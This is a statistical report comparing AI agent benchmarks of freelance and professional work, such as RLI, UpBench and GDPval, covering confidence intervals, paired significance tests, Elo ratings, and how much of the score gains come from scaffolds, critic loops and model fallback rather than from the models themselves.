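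The relative gain is also a poor way to compare the models. Claude's is the smallest mainly because it completed twice as many jobs to begin with. The three gains are very similar in percentage points.

Feedback may not explain all of the gain. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry failed jobs without comments, so some of the gain could come from having a second attempt. They also did not measure how often evaluators agreed. Only failed jobs were retried, so a job could move from fail to pass but not from pass to fail, and inconsistent marking would raise the pass rate even if the work stayed the same.

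However, Claude would probably have completed a few more jobs if it had retried every failure. The published success rates on retries imply that it retried about 159 of its 194 failures. Yi and colleagues estimated that the success rate would level off at 57% with further rounds, but they fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to three data points, which is too little data to establish a ceiling.

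Even a modest gain can be worth paying for. Yi and colleagues give the expected value of a method as *sV* − *c*, where *s* is its success rate, *V* is the value of the finished job and *c* is the cost. Feedback is therefore worthwhile when the job's value exceeds

*V*\* = (extra cost of feedback) / (gain in success rate)

If feedback added $10 to the cost of a job, GPT-5's gain of 0.14 would justify it for jobs worth more than about $71.

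The agents' very limited tools probably matter more than any of these details. They had tools for reading text attachments, but the most common attachments were JPG images. They also could not search the web or open websites, yet one of Upwork's sample jobs was to copy a list of banks from a website, and another was to find marketing contacts at American app companies. Lead generation, or finding sales contacts, dominates the sales and marketing category, where GPT-5 completed 7% of jobs on its own. It completed 53% in software development, which depends less on outside information.

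The RLI left out content writing partly because AI could already do it, but in UpBench, working alone, Claude completed 51% of writing jobs, GPT-5 14% and Gemini 4%. Gemini's failures are more likely due to requirements about links, word counts and file formats, and to criteria as arbitrary as the one for the blog post's title, than to unacceptable writing in 96% of jobs.

### GDPval asks which version experts prefer

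The tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) are the kind of work people do in salaried jobs, but none were sold on a marketplace. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published scores cover 220 of them. A task takes an expert 7 hours on average, and its estimated dollar value is the hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage.

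Another expert from the same occupation compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's, without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. These comparisons took over an hour on average, far longer than RLI verdicts. Even without labels, the writing could still reveal which deliverable was the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

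The result measures preference, not completion. The AI's version can win without being good enough to use if both versions are poor, or lose even though a client would have paid for it if both are excellent.

The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

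Counting ties as wins makes these scores look better than they are. GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of its comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%, so it won or tied 70.9%. If two equally good professionals tied that often, each would win 39.5% and therefore win or tie 60.5%. GPT-5.2 is thus about 10 percentage points above parity with human experts, rather than the 21 it would be if parity were 50%.

GDPval also removes some of the difficulty of real work. The instructions contain the full context, and the model answers once without asking questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its performance fell.

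Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, found that GDPval and its offshoots were still the most common general benchmark in announcements of new models in November 2026. They also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because its tasks date from before agents were in wide use. They were launching a rival test, but a GDPval score of 83.0% does leave limited room for telling strong models apart.

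### Newer tests mostly imitate paid jobs

Several tests from 2026 resemble commissioned work, but they use new tasks instead of jobs that clients had paid for. *Tendem* (2026), which describes a service combining AI with human workers, contains the test closest to the RLI. The service's developers wrote tasks to match the mix on freelance platforms and compared their service with AI agents and with hired freelancers. They were testing their own product, which is a reason for some caution about the results. Hiring people to do the same tasks is a good idea, though, because it shows how often a human meets the standard, a figure the RLI does not have.

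Unlike the other tests, *DeliverBench* (2026) uses projects that run in stages, with new information arriving along the way, and the agent has to build on its own earlier deliverables. A first-stage mistake that the agent doesn't go back and fix can spoil the last stage. The test has only eleven projects, so one success changes the rate by 9 percentage points.

The tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026) are ordinary digital tasks that a user might hand to an agent, not paid jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each completed 42 of 77 tasks (54.5%), the top score. On the RLI, they scored 21.3% and 17.9%, respectively. A person who trusts one of them with everyday tasks may therefore be disappointed by its work on a freelance project such as a floor plan.

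### Why the rates differ so widely

News reports often give a completion rate without explaining much about what it measures. In July 2026, for example, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents could complete about one in four tasks in a benchmark from UC Berkeley. The best scores at that point were 15.8% on the RLI and 83.0% on GDPval. Some of this spread comes from comparing different models, but a single model's scores also differ between benchmarks.

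| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | 1.7% | 2.1% to 2.5% |
| UpBench, working alone | 19.6% | No published score |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| SWE-Lancer, coding problems | No published score | 74.6% |

The setups also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tests. But GPT-5's rate on GDPval is 23 times its rate on the RLI, and different tools alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

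The choice of jobs is probably the largest cause. Upwork picked work that agents had a reasonable chance of completing, while the RLI's makers left out most writing. Kan and colleagues went furthest in choosing hard tasks. They looked for ones in fields such as chip design and law that current models would usually fail, and the best model scored 12%. A test's makers can therefore set the starting rate almost anywhere, and a low score may show only that they chose hard tasks.

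Length seems to explain less of the gap between RLI and GDPval results. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but agents did no worse on the RLI's longer projects than on its shorter ones. Replacing the longer projects with shorter ones of the same kind might therefore barely change the score.

File types are a better explanation for the difference. SWE-Lancer patches are text, and GDPval relies heavily on documents, spreadsheets and slides, with some video and design files. The RLI has far more 3D models, animation, audio and games, which are hard for agents to inspect. The quality of the human work probably doesn't explain the difference, because GDPval's experienced professionals should be at least as hard to match as the RLI's freelancers.

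The same deliverable can pass under one grading method and fail under another. The dull but complete booking-app screens could pass UpBench's rubric, and they would win on GDPval if the professional's version were worse. If a programmer turned them into a working app, the app could also pass an end-to-end test, which would check what the buttons do rather than how they look. But an RLI evaluator would probably reject the screens, because a reasonable client would not pay a designer for them.

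The gap is wider still when a test gives partial credit. On Epoch AI's own work, the best agents met about two-thirds of the requirements, but Hong found that none, even among newer models, met the standard for an employee. An analysis can get most things right and still contain an error that makes it unusable.

The table below shows what each of the main tests counts as a success and the highest score for it in the sources discussed here. The scores come from different dates, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty.

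| Test | Where the jobs come from | What counts as completed | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 projects by freelancers, mostly from Upwork | Most evaluators find that the work would satisfy a reasonable client at least as well as the professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| SWE-Lancer, coding | Paid software tasks from Upwork | The code passes end-to-end tests | 81.4% on the IC Diamond set (February 2026) |
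| SWE-Lancer, management | Proposals for paid software tasks from Upwork | The model picks the proposal that the original manager picked | No separate recent score |
| UpBench | 322 simple, paid jobs from Upwork | The work passes every critical and important item on an expert's rubric | 39.8% alone, 51.2% after one round of feedback (November 2025) |
| GDPval | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Nothing counts as completed; the score is how often experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 83.0% (March 2026) |

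## How large must a difference be before it is more than chance?

An agent that completes 38 of 240 projects might complete 33 or 44 of a different 240, or of the same 240 on another day. Scale AI states on its leaderboard that there is no confidence interval for the automation rate, and Anthropic's November 2026 table has no margins of error either. The ranges and tests below are therefore this report's own calculations, based on the project counts.

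### A range for each score

An agent's true rate is the share of projects it would complete if it attempted an unlimited number like those in the RLI. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from an agent's test results. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of projects. It works badly for low scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 2 projects, it gives a range from −0.3% to 2.0%. For an agent that completed none, it gives exactly 0% to 0%, as if one test had proved that the agent could never succeed. In simulated tests with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these supposed 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One of the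 methods they recommend instead is the *Wilson interval*:

range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms move the centre slightly towards 50% and stop the range from going below zero. For Manus, which completed 6 projects, the centre is 3.2% and the range extends 2.1 points either way.

| Agent | Projects completed | Score | 95% range |
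|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% | 13.6% to 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

### The 2025 ranking was mostly noise

The six agents of October 2025 completed between 2 and 6 projects each, for a total of 25 in 1,440 attempts. If they were all equally good, with a true rate of 1.7%, each would complete about four projects on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.0. The actual counts had a standard deviation of only 1.5. The highest count among six equally good agents would usually be six or seven, and Manus, the leader, completed six.

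The agents may still differ in ability, even though the test could not distinguish them. When Scale AI tried an agent in more than one environment, the leaderboard shows its best result, which adds a little luck to the score. For an agent that completes about three projects per run, taking the better of two runs adds roughly one project on average.

The later rises are far too large to be chance. If the two agents being compared had the same true completion rate, a gap as large as the one from Manus to Fable 5 (6 to 38 projects) or from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (38 to 99) would appear less than once in a million tests. A gap as large as the one between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic published on the same day, would appear only a few times in a million.

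### Comparing two agents on the same projects

The ranges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 overlap slightly, between 11.8% and 12.5%, but overlap is a poor test of whether a difference is due to chance. Comparing the ranges also leaves out the fact that both agents attempted the same 240 projects, so neither had an easier set.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference between two scores is

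Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term, the covariance, is larger when the two agents tend to succeed on the same projects. A larger covariance makes the difference between their success rates vary less by chance.

For pass-or-fail results, the standard paired method is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the projects where exactly one of the two agents succeeded. If the agents are equally good, each of these projects is like a coin toss, and the *p-value* is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

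Nobody has published the results project by project, so it is unknown how many of Opus 4.8's 20 successes were also among Fable 5's 38. The number must be between 0 and 20, and the test can be worked out for each possibility.

| Completed by both | Only by Fable 5 | Only by Opus 4.8 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.000008 |
| 15 | 23 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 28 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 33 | 15 | 0.013 |
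| 0 | 38 | 20 | 0.025 |

Fable 5's lead is statistically significant whatever the overlap. The overlaps in the bottom rows are unlikely, because two agents whose successes were independent would both complete about three of the same projects, and agents that are good at the same kinds of work should have more in common.

Wang (2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of a paired difference (its typical chance error) is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For Fable 5, this rule gives a rough estimate of an overlap of 12 or 13 projects and a p-value of about 0.002 or 0.003. Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may fit freelance work less well.

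By the same rule, two agents that score near 20% must differ by about 12 projects for the difference to be significant, and two that score near 41% must differ by about 15.

A gap of five projects or fewer cannot be significant when each agent is run only once. Even if one agent completes everything another does and five projects more, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. A gap of six can be significant. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 and Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, both of five projects, are therefore not significant, and neither is the whole rise in the best score from Manus to Opus 4.6, which was four projects. Opus 5.5's lead of eight over Fable 5.1 is significant only if Opus 5.5 completed at least 41 of the 43 projects that Fable 5.1 did.

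Testing many pairs creates another problem, because one comparison in 20 between equal agents will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. After correcting for the 36 possible pairs, it found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The mid-2026 RLI update compared three new models, which make three pairs, so a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by three. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is still significant if the two share at least four projects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to test several models together.

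### Projects, reruns and judges

A score can vary by chance, depending on which projects are in the test, how the agent behaves on that run, and how the judges vote. Each source of variation has a different remedy.

Miller separates the first two with a standard result. If *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of completing project *i*, and *p* is the average of these chances, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*pᵢ*) + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

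The first term on the right reflects differences between projects, and the second reflects the agent's inconsistency on a single project. The second term would be zero for an agent that always completed the same 38 projects, and the first would be zero for an agent with a 15.8% chance of completing each project. A Wilson interval from a single run already includes both kinds of variation, so it doesn't need to be widened for reruns.

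The intervals assume that the projects are independent of each other. Miller describes a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. RLI projects in the same category may also succeed or fail together. With 23 categories of about ten projects and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Fable 5's range would widen from 11.8–21.0% to about 10–23%. The rises of 2026 would still be clearly larger than chance could explain.

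The best evidence on reruns comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Across runs with identical setups, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that small early difference led the agent to a different solution.

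An agent's total score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary a lot. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of a web agent can have nearly identical totals but different results on many individual tasks.

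An agent's results may vary more from run to run on long jobs, because it has more chances to go wrong early. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. Variation was greatest on complex tasks involving several applications. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations.

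Neither Scale AI nor the Center for AI Safety has published repeated runs of the RLI, but Wang's results allow an estimate. Wang found that models' chances on individual questions tend to follow a distribution in which inconsistency makes up half the total variance. If that is true of the RLI, rerunning Fable 5 on the same projects would change its count by about 4 projects (one standard deviation). Two runs of the same agent would then often differ by as much as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did. The same estimate for Fable 5.2 is about 5 projects, so a lucky run cannot explain its 48-project lead.

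Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces the inconsistency but not the differences between projects. Under the same assumption, even endless reruns would narrow the range around Fable 5's score by only about 30%. Reruns help more when two agents attempt the same projects, because the projects' difficulty partly cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired comparison of averaged runs.

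In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. The RLI has half as many projects, so it would need roughly twice as many runs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, so one run could cost up to $36,000. People would then have to judge every deliverable again.

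Disagreement between judges probably adds less. At the 2025 agreement rate, judges would split on about 20 projects per agent. If a new panel decided those projects by coin toss, the count would typically change by about two. The Wilson interval also includes this random error, but it doesn't include bias from a panel that is consistently too generous. Adding projects or repeating runs wouldn't reveal that bias.

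### How the Elo score works

Because the automation rate gives no partial credit, Mazeika and colleagues based their Elo score on direct comparisons between the agents' deliverables.

Projects and pairs of agents were picked at random, and each pair was compared on at least 10 projects (the median was 25). Each evaluator saw both AI deliverables in random order, along with the professional's version as a reference, and judged which was closer to completing the project and which was better overall. The first judgment decided the comparison unless both agents had completed the project, in which case the second did. Two evaluators voted, and a third joined if they disagreed. A tie counted as half a win for each side. Evaluators often disagreed about whether there was a tie, but they chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

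The researchers combined these results with the verdicts on each agent against the human professionals, and fitted a *Bradley-Terry model*. This gives every competitor a single rating *R*, from which it predicts the chance that *A* beats *B*:

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400))

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of having its work preferred, and a 400-point lead raises that chance to 91%. The researchers chose the ratings that best fit all the comparisons. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so they could set the human professionals at 1,000 without changing any prediction. An agent would score above 1,000 if evaluators usually preferred its work to the professionals'.

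To estimate the uncertainty, they used a *bootstrap*. They drew a new set of projects at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings. They did this 100 times and took the middle 95% of each agent's ratings as its confidence interval.

The table lists the 2025 ratings, including both setups the researchers tried for GPT-5. The third column shows the result of applying the formula to each agent's rating and the human rating of 1,000.

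| Agent | Elo score | Predicted success against the professional | Measured automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5, command line | 436 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, desktop | 431 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

ChatGPT agent completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but has a higher rating, which suggests that its failed projects were slightly better. But the difference is only 13 points, which gives ChatGPT agent a 52% chance of winning a comparison between the two, so it may well be due to chance.

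Larger differences between agents are much easier to detect by comparing their work directly than by comparing their automation rates. About 100 direct comparisons, not counting ties, would have an 80% chance of showing that the 64% preference for Manus's work over Gemini's was more than chance. If the agents' true automation rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, showing that Manus's was higher would take more than 900 projects for each agent.

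Elo intervals have weaknesses too. Wang points out that a rating mixes an agent's results against one rival with its results against all the others, so a single margin of error per agent can't be right for every pair. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small samples, and many pairs of agents in the RLI were compared on only about 25 projects.

### Why Manus's rating does not match its automation rate

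Manus's rating of 509 predicts that it would match or beat the professional on 5.6% of projects, or about 13, but it completed 6. A fitted rating doesn't have to reproduce any single result, because each agent has one rating fitted to all of its comparisons.

Based only on their success rates against the professionals, Manus (2.5%) would have a rating of 364 and Gemini (0.8%) would have a rating of 170. That 194-point gap implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's 75% of the time. If they preferred it less often in direct comparisons, no pair of ratings could match all three results, and the fitted ratings would be a compromise among them.

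A compromise can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions are too high for all seven entries. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, the errors in the human professionals' predicted results cancel out across their opponents, so if the predictions are too high for some agents, they must be too low for others. Counting ties as half a win makes the mismatch larger, because the automation rate counts a tie with the professional as a full success.

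Something else must have brought the agents' Elo scores closer to the humans' score. Researchers often add a penalty for extreme ratings when they fit such scores, which would have this effect. The fit may also have used verdicts from before the audit that removed wrongly accepted projects. Mazeika and colleagues mention neither possibility. Whatever the cause, the Elo score is more useful for ranking weak agents than for estimating how many projects they can complete, which the automation rate measures directly.

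## How much of a gain comes from the setup and not the model?

The best RLI score rose in 2026 by more than chance can explain, but part of the rise may come from changes to the setup rather than better models.

### What changed between October 2025 and mid-2026

Mazeika and colleagues gave agents fairly modest resources in 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was trying to make sure that a weak setup didn't make the models seem less capable than they were.

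| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands or Scale AI's computer-use scaffold; Manus and ChatGPT agent used their own | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's, both with an added tool for operating a desktop |
| Software | Command line and file tools; a desktop only in some runs | Full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs |
| Time per project | One hour by default in Scale AI's scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
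| Graphics processor | None listed | One Nvidia A100 for projects that need it |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

The programs included Blender for 3D models, FreeCAD for technical drawings, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. They let an agent make and inspect many of the file types that gave agents trouble in 2025. The graphics processor speeds up jobs such as rendering an animation, which could easily take longer than a one-hour session allows.

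The higher spending cap probably did little by itself. In 2025 the agents spent 8% of the $30 cap on average and never exceeded it. Most of them therefore stopped for reasons other than the cap, such as considering the job finished, and a bigger budget only helps if something keeps the agent working.

At least one other setup came in between. Opus 4.6 completed its 10 projects in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work. Scale AI ranks results from all these setups in one list, and the methods section on its leaderboard still describes the 2025 environments and the $30 budget, so a reader could easily conclude that Fable 5 and GPT-5 worked under the same conditions.

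### How the critic loop works

The worker-critic loop divides each project between two agents:

1. The worker reads the brief and input files and produces a deliverable.
2. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. If the critic finds faults, the worker revises the deliverable.
4. They repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

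Human evaluators then judge the result. The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improved the work and made extra spending more useful, but it doesn't give scores both with and without the loop. It also doesn't name the model that acts as the critic.

Upwork's UpBench gives a rough idea of how much feedback can help. One round of human comments multiplied the odds of success by between 1.6 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 2.1 (GPT-5). If the critic had the same effect on Opus 4.6, its total would rise from 10 projects to between 15 and 20. Opus 4.8 completed 20 with the loop, so the loop alone could account for half to all of the difference between the two models. This estimate probably overstates the loop's effect, because UpBench's evaluators had an expert's rubric, while a critic agent has to find the faults by itself.

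The loop can also help a strong model much more than a weak one. Suppose a share *a* of first drafts is acceptable, the critic can see what is wrong with a share *d* of the others, and each revision fixes a visible fault with probability *f*. If revisions never spoil good work, the completion rate after *n* rounds is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*]

Take an invented older model with *a* = 4%, *d* = 20% and *f* = 5%, and a newer one for which all three are twice as high. Without the loop, they complete 4% and 8% of projects. After five rounds, they complete 8.3% and 23.1%. The same loop adds about 4 percentage points to the older model's rate and 15 to the newer model's, because the newer model writes better first drafts, notices more faults and fixes more of them. (This assumes that each model acts as its own critic.)

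### What the scaffold comparisons show

The most direct evidence on the RLI comes from GPT-5, which completed 4 projects from the command line and 2 with a desktop. If the two runs were independent, these counts are compatible with a desktop doing anything from cutting GPT-5's completion rate by 95% to more than tripling it.

GPT-5's Elo scores are more informative. The command-line version leads the desktop version by 5 points, so evaluators would prefer its work only about 51% of the time. Access to a desktop therefore seems to have made little difference to GPT-5's work overall.

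Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the desktop. Mazeika and colleagues list image, speech and video generators only among the tools in OpenHands, the command-line scaffold. Scale AI states on its leaderboard that all agents had them. If the paper is right, the lack of media tools could have offset the benefit of a desktop.

Other comparisons on the leaderboard either changed less of the setup or changed other things too. GPT-5.2's results differed by one project between two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting. Manus gained one project over three versions, but a new version can change the underlying model as well as the scaffold. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

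Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, allows a slightly better comparison. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex, 23.0% in a scaffold called Ale Claw and 21.1% in OpenClaw. The choice of scaffold changed the pass rate by at most 2.9 points, which is far from doubling it. Ale Claw did best when the test gave partial credit, at 45.8% against 42.8% for Codex, so the best scaffold can depend on the scoring rule. None of the three comparisons shows the combined effect of adding a critic, 23 more hours and a desktop with professional software.

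### Testing each model in each setup

To separate the effect of the model from that of the setup, researchers need to test both an older and a newer model in both the older and the newer setup, which gives four results. Only two of the four exist for the rise from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects in an older setup, and Fable 5 completed 38 in the new one. The numbers in the two middle columns below are invented to show how different contributions from the model and the setup could produce the same published scores.

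| Invented case | Opus 4.6, old setup | Opus 4.6, new setup | Fable 5, old setup | Fable 5, new setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | 10 | 14 | 34 | 38 |
| Mostly the setup | 10 | 32 | 16 | 38 |
| Only together | 10 | 10 | 16 | 38 |

In the "mostly the model" case, the new setup adds 4 projects with either model, and the new model adds 24 in either setup. In the "mostly the setup" case, the new setup adds 22 and the new model adds 6.

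In the "only together" case, Opus 4.6 can't use the new tools and gains nothing from them, while Fable 5 gains 22 projects. Statisticians call this an *interaction*:

interaction = newer model's gain from the new setup − older model's gain from the new setup

The interaction here is 22 − 0 = 22 projects. With an interaction this large, the share of the rise credited to the model depends on whether researchers change the model or the setup first. If they change the model first, they will credit 6 projects to the model and 22 to the setup. If they change the setup first, they will credit all 28 to the model.

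Running only one of the two missing tests could be misleading. If researchers ran only Fable 5 in the old setup and it completed 16 projects, they could not tell whether the new setup would help every model or only the newest. If they ran only Opus 4.6 in the new setup and it completed 10 to 14, they could not tell whether Fable 5 needed the new setup.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether researchers measure it in projects or odds, so they have to choose one before they look for an interaction. A setup that doubled every agent's odds of success would take Opus 4.6 from 10 projects to about 19, and Fable 5 from about 21 to 38. Fable 5 would gain almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, even though the odds would double for both.

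BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, does have results for all four combinations. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores from Anthropic's technical documents for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), each run as one agent and as several working together.

| | One agent | Several agents | Gain from the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points |
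| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 points |
| Gain from the model | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | |

The model and the setup each account for roughly half of the rise from 84.3% to 93.3%, with a small interaction between them. Several copies of Opus 4.8 did slightly better than a single Mythos 5. A change of setup can therefore raise scores as much as a new generation of model. However, web search isn't much like freelance design, and scores this high leave less room for a large gain.

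### What the mid-2026 scores can still show

The Center for AI Safety's chart of its mid-2026 results shows the three new scores beside older ones from older setups. The results include no older model rerun in the new setup, but the scores can still be used to set a rough limit on how much that setup could have helped the older models.

Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects in the new setup, and Opus 4.6 completed 10 in the old one. If Opus 4.6 would have done no better than Opus 4.8 in the new setup, the change of setup could have added at most about 10 projects to its total. Similarly, GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects in the new setup and GPT-5.2 completed 6 in the old one, so the change could have added at most 9 to GPT-5.2's total. Chance could move either limit by several projects. Even so, the "mostly the setup" case in the table is very unlikely, because it has Opus 4.6 completing 32 projects.

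No similar limit exists for Fable 5. It might have completed 30 projects in the old setup or only 15.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 comes closest to a fair test of the models. Both ran in Claude Code on the same desktop, at high effort, with the same time limit and a critic. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8, so most of that lead probably comes from the model.

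However, Fable 5's spending cap was three times Opus 4.8's. The Center for AI Safety explains that Fable 5's tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) cost more, and that it set the caps high enough for most projects to finish. If Fable 5's tokens cost less than three times as much as Opus 4.8's, Fable 5 could still read and write more before reaching its cap. The Center for AI Safety plans to study the effect of spending in more detail. Until then, it would be useful to count how many of Opus 4.8's failures reached the $50 cap. If only a few did, a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

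### When another model does the work

Some requests to Fable 5 in mid-2026 never reached it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic screened each request for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Claude Code, the weaker Opus 4.8 automatically answered any flagged request. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who looked only at the answers could miss it.

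The Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5 in Claude Code but doesn't report how often this happened on the RLI. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found it on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, while evaluators reported about 35% on Agents' Last Exam. The RLI consists largely of design, audio, architecture and web work, so its rate was probably at the lower end of that range.

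If Opus 4.8 had done all the work on 8% of the projects and succeeded at its usual rate of 8.3%, Fable 5 would have completed 16.5% of the rest, slightly more than its published 15.8%. If Opus 4.8 had done 35% of the projects, Fable 5 would have completed 19.9% of the rest. Even that would not change the overall result much, and in practice Opus 4.8 would probably have answered only some of the requests within a project.

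Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 also suggests a small effect. In R&D World's table, both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and their scores were 0.3 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The largest gap was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

Whether a fallback model answers refused questions or they count as failures can matter far more on science tests. Vals AI, another testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Including the fallback makes sense for the RLI because a client who uses Fable 5 in Claude Code gets the combined performance of both models, though the score then describes that product more than Fable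 5 alone.

### The setup behind the November scores

Anthropic's product page lists no scaffold, time limit, spending cap or cost per project for the November 2026 RLI runs, and doesn't mention a critic. The only setting it gives for Fable 5.2 is high effort. According to the page, other scores reflect each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted, so Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra presumably ran at higher settings than Fable 5.2. The effort setting is therefore unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead, although a model at maximum effort could use up a limited budget before finishing.

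Price and speed may have given Fable 5.2 a modest advantage. Its tokens cost 20% less than Fable 5.1's, so a fixed dollar budget buys 25% more of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the model as up to 30% faster, which allows more work within a fixed time limit. But when the cap tripled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the gain was only 18 projects, and most of that was probably due to the model. The 25% increase in tokens is therefore very unlikely to explain a gain of 56 projects.

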